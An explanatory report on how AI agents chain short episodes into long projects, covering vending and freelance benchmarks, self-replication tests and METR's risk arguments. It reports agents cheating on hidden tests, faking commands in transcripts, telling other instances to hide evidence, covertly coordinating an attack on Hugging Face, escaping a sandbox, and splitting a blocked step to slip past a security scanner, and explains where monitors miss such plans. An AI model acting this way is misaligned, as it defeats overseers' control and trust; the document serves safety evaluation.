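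Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of about $2,218 over five runs, and o3-mini averaged $907. One person who played for five hours finished with $844. But Claude's worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and every model had runs that went badly wrong.

In its shortest run, Claude mistakenly believed that an order had already arrived, so its attempts to fill the machine failed. This mistake permanently ended the business's income. Claude concluded that the business was collapsing, announced its closure by email and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee continued. The researchers found no clear link between these failures and when the context window filled up, so they doubt that limited memory was the cause.

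Earning money in this test involved small plans as well as adding up small gains, because an agent had to order goods days before it could sell them. *AutoVend* (2026), a paper on a newer vending benchmark, notes that a seller's decisions affect its inventory and cash long after it makes them. In Claude's best run, the agent kept ordering new goods instead of moving the ones it already had from storage to the machine. Net worth included unsold goods at their wholesale price, which hid part of the problem. Only one of the ten runs by the two best models produced a cash balance above the initial $500.

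The second version scores models only on their cash at the end. *Vending-Bench 2*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a simulated year with hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In a competitive test, three models ran rival machines for a simulated year, and Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The competition, scoring and running time all differ from the original test, so the results aren't directly comparable. The money and customers were simulated in every version.

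### A real shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested the same kind of business with real customers and money. Andon Labs and Anthropic put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop started as a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. The model chose what to sell, set prices and dealt with customers by chat. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window.

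In the first phase, with Claude Sonnet 3.7, the shop lost money. The model turned down a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It told customers to pay into a made-up account and sold metal cubes for less than they cost. When a customer questioned its discounts, it announced a plan to end them, then began offering them again within days. Earning money requires only modest coherence, such as keeping prices above cost from week to week, but the model fell short of it.

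The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, with better tools. The inventory system showed what each item had cost, and the agent could collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also told it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, one of the most useful changes. Weekly losses became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London, but Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed a lot of human support.

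A second agent acted as the shop's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but this agent approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic attributes the agent's poor judgment partly to the fact that it used the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of the chief executive.

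People delivered the goods, filled the shelves, approved every purchase and stopped some serious mistakes. For example, both agents were ready to contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Without that help, one such mistake could ruin a real business, which is the weekly risk in the growth example.

Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters try to exploit the agents. According to Futurism, the agents started with $1,000 and ruined the business by buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Customers of the shop in Anthropic's office also tried to trick it, but they had largely stopped demanding discounts by the time its results improved.

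### Freelance jobs

Shops depend on connected decisions, while freelance jobs are closer to the 250 separate tasks in the example. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had cost $200 and taken 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

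The best agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Mazeika and colleagues valued its successes at $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, based on what the freelancers had charged, though nobody paid the agent. That is only 1.2% of the total value, so Manus had succeeded mostly on cheaper projects.

Progress since then has been fast. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By 10 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to the Dutch news article *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026). The next two models in the ranking, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, were at about 21%.

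The July results also bear on whether time horizons limit this kind of earning. Success rates didn't fall as projects took people longer, and if anything they rose slightly. The models couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. On varied work, how long a job takes a person is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it.

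An agent that judged its own work would still have trouble. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, which approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when human judges approved only 6.25%. The human judges therefore rejected at least 65% of the projects it approved. Real clients could refuse to pay for such work and leave bad reviews, so the agent might lose future jobs as well as the current one.

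The index doesn't cover finding clients or talking to them, and people had already written complete instructions for each job. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that such tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can take over whole professions. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

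### Copies as a resource

An agent could in principle increase the number of copies of itself that are running, as well as its money. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests some of the skills this would require in a set of evaluations called RepliBench. The evaluations cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing the model on it and keeping it running there. One task is to buy computing power from a cloud provider. The tests run in an isolated environment and use simulated versions of outside services where possible.

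According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still judged models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", where they would have to carry out several actions in a row undetected. It also had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

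Models did best on simplified versions of the early steps, obtaining money and computing power. They struggled with the later steps, installing copies and keeping them running. Those steps matter because the expected number of copies grows only if (1 + *r*)(1 − *h*) is greater than 1, where *r* is the rate at which running copies produce new ones and *h* is the weekly chance that a copy shuts down. Money and computing power can raise *r*, but a model that can't keep its copies running has a high *h*.

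Self-replication is also more like a plan than a stock of resources until the first new copy works, because every step has to succeed. If a model had an independent 60% chance of completing each of the four steps, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. For this reason, UK AISI treats the tests mainly as a way to show that a model can't replicate. A model that fails the component tasks probably can't replicate, but one that passes them all might still fail to.

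AISI's figures end in the third quarter of 2025, before the release of the models that raised the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 41.3%. Newer models may well do better on RepliBench too, though the index's freelance projects test few of the same skills.

### What limits the earnings

An agent's earnings have to cover the computing costs of failed attempts as well as successful ones. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* and each attempt costs *c*, it breaks even at a price of *c/p*. In July, the Center for AI Safety let Claude Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If it spent the full $150 each time, it would need about $950 per accepted project to break even at a 15.8% success rate, compared with an average price of $633. At a 41.3% success rate, the break-even price would be about $363, still above the median price of $200. Most attempts should cost less than the limit, so these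 figures overstate the actual costs, but even a fairly high success rate doesn't guarantee a profit.

An agent can improve its chances by taking only jobs it does well, such as sound effects, logos and reports. But other people can run the same model on the same jobs, and competition would then push prices down towards the cost of the computing. Mazeika and colleagues measure this with *autoflation*, the percentage fall in the cost of completing all their projects when using the cheapest acceptable method for each. Every project that an agent can do cheaply reduces both that cost and what the next agent can expect to earn from similar work.

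In the test with three rival vending machines, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price by email and soon sold below it, Vending Times reports. Each machine's earnings then depended on its rivals' prices as well as on how well its own agent ran it.

Growth can also stop for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. Banks and cloud providers check their customers' identities, and an agent may need a person or company to hold an account and take legal responsibility for it. Providers can also close accounts, which cuts off future income and may erase a reputation built over many jobs. Having many accounts doesn't protect an operator if one provider closes them all at once, which is the shared risk in the table.

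### Spending the money

Using accumulated resources well usually requires a plan. At the Remote Labor Index's average of about $22 an hour, the 1,000-hour project would cost about $22,000 in freelance labour. An agent with that much money could hire one person to work on the project for six months and keep all of it in mind. The agent would then make far fewer decisions, but it would still have to choose a worthwhile project, describe it correctly, pick a competent person and judge the result.

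These decisions require a kind of judgment that agents have been slower to acquire. The shopkeeper in Project Vend, which had no authority to hire anyone, tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Claude Fable 5.2 seems much more capable. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a user who asked for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model compared 22 ideas, chose a service that tells equipment sellers about upcoming public works, and read the agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues.

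The $20,000 was the user's target, so it isn't evidence of what the business can earn. Reading another government's agenda adds a little to the service, and a mistake in one entry does limited damage. But the choice of business came first, and if few equipment sellers want the service, reading more agendas won't make it profitable.

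## Does a short time horizon rule out a dangerous long project?

Evaluators have used short time horizons as evidence that an AI system can't cause a catastrophe. The argument goes like this:

1. The harm requires a project that would take a skilled person a long time, say 1,000 hours.
2. The agent's time horizon is only about 20 hours, so it would almost certainly fail at a 1,000-hour task.
3. Therefore, the agent can't cause the harm.

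The conclusion follows only if the agent has to do the whole project in one run without help. Chaining casts doubt on that unstated assumption, not on the two premises. In the retry model, a chain's effective horizon depends on how much faulty work the checks miss. If they miss 2%, a 20-hour agent has an even chance of getting the 1,000-hour project right. If they miss 70%, its effective horizon is only about 29 hours.

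A short time horizon also doesn't rule out occasional success on a long project. If an agent has a 50% success rate on 20-hour tasks and fails at a constant rate, it would complete a 100-hour project in one run about 3% of the time. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 96%. Copies of a model tend to fail at the same tasks, so repeated attempts would help less than this. Still, a 50% success rate is the wrong threshold for a harm that only has to happen once.

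The argument needs the stronger premise that no affordable combination of episodes, notes, instances and human help could complete the project. An evaluator could defend this premise by showing that the project is hard to divide into short episodes, that the people who might attempt it lack the money or access, or that someone would notice the chain of episodes and stop it. The last defence doesn't depend on the agent being weak, so it could hold even for an agent with a very long time horizon.

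### METR's 20-hour bound

In November 2025, METR used time horizons to assess GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It considered two developments that could lead to AI systems taking control from people. One was AI making AI researchers more than ten times as fast. The other was *rogue replication*, in which AI systems obtain the resources to operate without people and keep them despite attempts to shut the systems down. METR had already concluded that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to lead to either. For the new model, it reasoned in four steps:

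1. It measured a horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the existing trend.
2. It estimated how fast OpenAI's models had been improving, and allowed for OpenAI having had equally capable models 60 days before release.
3. It projected six months ahead and took a value near the top of the range, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. To allow for other ways of making the projection, it settled on an upper bound of 20 hours.
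4. It judged that agents with a 20-hour horizon would still be too weak for either development.

METR tested whether a different scaffold would raise the horizon, but OpenAI's own scaffold and a simple one with compaction both seemed to do worse than METR's. METR reported no tests of several instances working together or of notes that outlast a run, so the 20-hour bound applies to a single episode.

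METR had other reasons for its judgment, and chaining weakens them less. It argued that in some areas, reviewing and correcting an AI's code takes more than 10% of the time that writing the code would take. If people keep doing that much of the work, then by Amdahl's law they can't become ten times as fast, however long the chain is. For rogue replication, METR argued that agents would need to be very reliable because people would be trying to catch them. Chaining lets agents retry a failed test many times, but they may not get a second chance after alerting a fraud investigator. METR's conclusion was therefore probably sounder than it would be if it rested on the 20-hour figure alone.

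The margin didn't last long. In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though METR's projection had covered only OpenAI's models.

### When the horizon can't be measured

A month later, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and couldn't obtain a reliable time horizon, because the result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the model's cheating attempts. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold, for example by extracting information about hidden tests.

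| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Its verdict therefore no longer depended on a measured horizon. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

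OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but rates them below OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement. These ratings apply to models, whereas users work with a model inside a scaffold. Buntz's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 alone on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and 91.9 in a mode that hands work to subagents, with about 28% fewer failures. The comparison doesn't account for cost, and most of the gains from teams in controlled experiments were also modest. But "GPT-5.6 Sol" clearly refers to several systems with different abilities.

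Testing a single agent also can't measure how instances affect one another. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR had already tried a broader kind of assessment in its first Frontier Risk Report, which its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and how the companies used and monitored them. It assessed the risk of a *rogue deployment*, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge or permission.

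METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. Agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They did much worse at stealth, strategic judgment and predicting what an adversary would do.

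METR's finding suggests that different harms become possible at different times, even if they would take a person equally long. Searching software for security flaws is easy to divide into parts, and the results are easy to check, so a chain of short episodes might soon manage a large search. Hiding a large deployment for the same number of hours requires skills that agents lack. A single horizon threshold for all dangerous projects would therefore be too lax for the search or too strict for the concealment.

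### People who direct the agents

A dangerous project doesn't need agents that can do all of it. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used its Claude model to break into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic disclosed the operation that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the company attributed it with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Qasim (2025) reports that the attackers succeeded against a small number of the targets, and that Claude carried out long sequences of tasks with limited human involvement.

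In this case, people supplied the goal and directed the agents. The agents needed no lasting aim of their own, because the group would still have wanted the information after each session ended. The case is evidence that people can use agents as part of a larger operation, but not that agents would start or sustain one themselves. The 80% to 90% figure measures how much of the work Claude did, so it is weak evidence of how long Claude could work without direction.

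Even so, the figure matters for risk. If it describes shares of labour, and the attackers were limited by their own time, then automating 80% of the work would let the same people attack five times as many organisations, and automating 90% would let them attack ten times as many. The horizon argument doesn't cover this kind of harm because it is only about whether an agent could do the project alone.

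### A project that nobody assigned

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of very difficult cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but many found a way to leave messages for one another in shared software. Some then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

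No person gave the agents this goal. Many of them had impossible tasks, so they looked for a general way to fool the program that scored them. According to METR, the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents already had the correct answers through cheating, but kept going because they wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them.

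The agents' messages worked as external memory. About ten hours after one agent started the main message board, a newcomer with the same task found it. The older agent gave the newcomer a file of its findings, and the newcomer became the main coordinator. The newcomer sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. METR found that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

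This is the clearest known case of agents chaining and dividing work towards a goal that nobody had given them. It is weaker evidence about projects that last for months:

- The activity METR studied lasted about five days and dropped sharply as agents' runs ended. OpenAI traces related activity from a first note on 12 May to 19 July, when it began stopping the tests, but this wasn't one continuous project.
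- OpenAI kept starting new agents with the same kinds of tasks, many of them impossible. The test itself therefore restarted the chain and gave each newcomer a reason to join. Nothing in METR's findings shows that the group could have replaced its members without this.
- The agents did not fully share a goal. Some got in one another's way, and others refused to take part or tried to stop the transfer of private data.
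- OpenAI found that the agents mainly responsible had used an unusually large amount of reasoning. They were not weak agents that became dangerous only by sharing notes.

In early July, before the attack, OpenAI rebuilt the shared software after an outage, which erased an earlier message board. By 8 July, agents had created a new one. The old notes were gone, so something else must have led agents to do this again. The tests gave them the same motive and similar opportunities, and training probably contributed. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. It believes the behaviour began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams. Deleting a chain's notes may therefore end one project but not stop agents from starting another.

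The incident also shows how an agent can adopt a goal from another agent's message. One agent stopped because the attack on Hugging Face seemed unauthorised. Another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued as though it now had permission. Menon and colleagues had found that an agent can inherit drift by reading a predecessor's record, but in this case the agent changed course after only a short message from a peer.

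METR's evidence has limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. The data also lacked a small part of the studied agents' communication.

### Does divided work make misaligned goals less worrying?

The LessWrong commenter who proposed measuring agents against a relay of people thought that relying heavily on divided work would probably also make misaligned goals less of a concern early on, partly because people would stay closely involved and could read the files that hold the project's memory.

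Two findings support this view. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But METR concluded that the software would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts (its *chain of thought*), would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

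However, being able to read a chain's notes helps only if someone reads them, and OpenAI hadn't run those monitors on the tests. One of its teams had noticed some of the messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant this was.

The volume of records also makes them hard to review. During the period METR studied, agents posted a message or file about every six seconds. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 580 hours to read them all, so other AI systems have to do most of the reading, and they may share the agents' blind spots. The records can also be misleading. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had made it look as though they ran one command when they had run another. METR saw this only on a small scale, and the agents were trying to deceive the scoring program, not people, but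 the same trick would mislead a person reading the transcript.

Human involvement in a project protects against agents with bad goals only if the people involved have good goals, and in the espionage campaign the danger came from the people directing the work.

### Can short horizons already have large effects?

Greenblatt and the commenter agreed that short horizons needn't prevent large effects, so those effects could arrive before any single agent has ambitious goals. But their views lead to different priorities. Short episodes might reassure a developer who worries mainly about the goals of individual agents, but a developer who worries about the effects of the whole chain would still need to watch how much work it gets done, whatever its agents' goals are.

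The share of the project that still needs a person limits those effects. METR's Progress Report found that agents were already doing significant engineering work at AI companies. If agents' share of the labour in AI research rose from 80% to 95%, the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law would rise from five times to twenty times. A forecast based only on horizons would miss this change, which could happen without any agent's horizon increasing, for example if better checks replaced human review.

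### Networks of limited systems

Some researchers expect general capability to come from many limited systems working together. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which each AI system performs a bounded task with limited time and resources. Together, the systems could provide any service people want, including developing better AI systems, without any of them being a general agent with long-term goals of its own.

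Drexler considered this a safer path because people could combine these services while keeping control of the overall plan. He also argued that people could prevent AI systems from colluding, for example by using systems with different abilities and aims and limiting the information they exchange.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the idea that groups of limited agents with complementary skills might be the first to reach general capability. It concludes, more cautiously, that aligning each agent separately won't be enough. The paper proposes that agents trade services inside controlled virtual economies, with transaction rules, records that outsiders can audit, reputations for individual agents and human oversight.

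The Hugging Face incident supports the caution. OpenAI had tried to limit communication, but the agents got around the limits. Many were copies of one model, so they lacked the diversity that Drexler relied on. They also divided up the work without anyone telling them to: some looked for weaknesses while others coordinated.

The incident doesn't show that connecting agents is enough to produce general capability. Kim and colleagues found that teams did no better on average than single agents with the same budget. The ExploitGym agents, however, pooled the computing power that OpenAI had given to hundreds of separate test runs. Comparing equal budgets makes sense for a company choosing between a team and a single agent, but for safety, the relevant budget is whatever the group could obtain, which may be hundreds of times what an evaluator gave one agent.

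### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model meant to work alone for very long periods, which the company had made available to some staff. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only in an internal chat. The benchmark's own instructions called for a public submission, so the model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and published the results. Earlier models had given up at that point.

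In another test, a security scanner blocked a step the model was trying to take. The model split the step into parts that the scanner didn't recognise and put them together later. Checking each action can therefore fail for much the same reason as checking each piece of a project. The harm appears only when someone looks at the pieces together.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes:

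- It built new tests from the failures it had seen. It argues that tests should match the length of the runs in actual use.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better, after finding that its models forgot them more often in long runs.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it until the user decides whether to continue.
- It made it easier for users to inspect long runs and see what the agent had done.

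OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI gave no numbers, and a replayed run doesn't always misbehave in the same way, so we can't tell how reliable the safeguards are.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its own agents to the Hugging Face attack. The monitor it describes follows one run from beginning to end, so it could miss a plan spread across hundreds of runs if no single run contains enough of the plan to reveal it. After the attack, OpenAI began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring for all tool-using training and tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity that triggered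 it. OpenAI is also training models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and to stop when a task is impossible.

### What should an evaluation measure?

If chaining can let an agent complete longer projects, an evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous project has to test the whole system over its full run. The result is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports the test conditions.

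| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What memory outlasts an episode, and who can change it | Notes can pass on progress, mistakes or another agent's goal |
| How many instances run, and whether they can communicate | Separate agents may pool their work even if nobody intends it |
| The total computing budget and running time | More money buys more attempts, checks and workers |
| The scaffold and its safeguards | The same model can behave very differently in another scaffold |
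| What people contributed | A person who supplies the plan removes one of the hardest parts |
| Who checked the result, and how | Undetected cheating can make a failure look like a success |

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise its surroundings during ExploitGym tasks. With the scaffold and instructions that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth. A model's test results in one scaffold may therefore be a poor guide to how dangerous it is in another, where it can be more or less dangerous than the tests suggest.

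Running a full project takes a long time. One instance of the four-hour agent, working three times as fast as a person, would need about 24 days without a break for the 1,000-hour project, even with perfect checks, while METR's whole evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks. Evaluators could run a few long projects in full and use shorter tests to estimate what happens at the handoffs between episodes. For example, they could replace an agent halfway through, plant a false statement in its notes or change the goal, and then measure how often its successors recover.

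There is rarely time for such tests before a release, which is one reason to prefer METR's proposal to assess each company periodically. Periodic assessments can also cover internal models, since agents running on them may already be doing damage before the models are released.

A failed test would still be weaker evidence than a successful one, because another scaffold might have worked. An evaluator could report, for example, that ten copies of a model with shared files, a $50,000 budget and no human help completed none of twenty three-month projects. This result would be far more informative than a time horizon, but it could become outdated once someone built a better scaffold or spent more money, even if the model didn't change.
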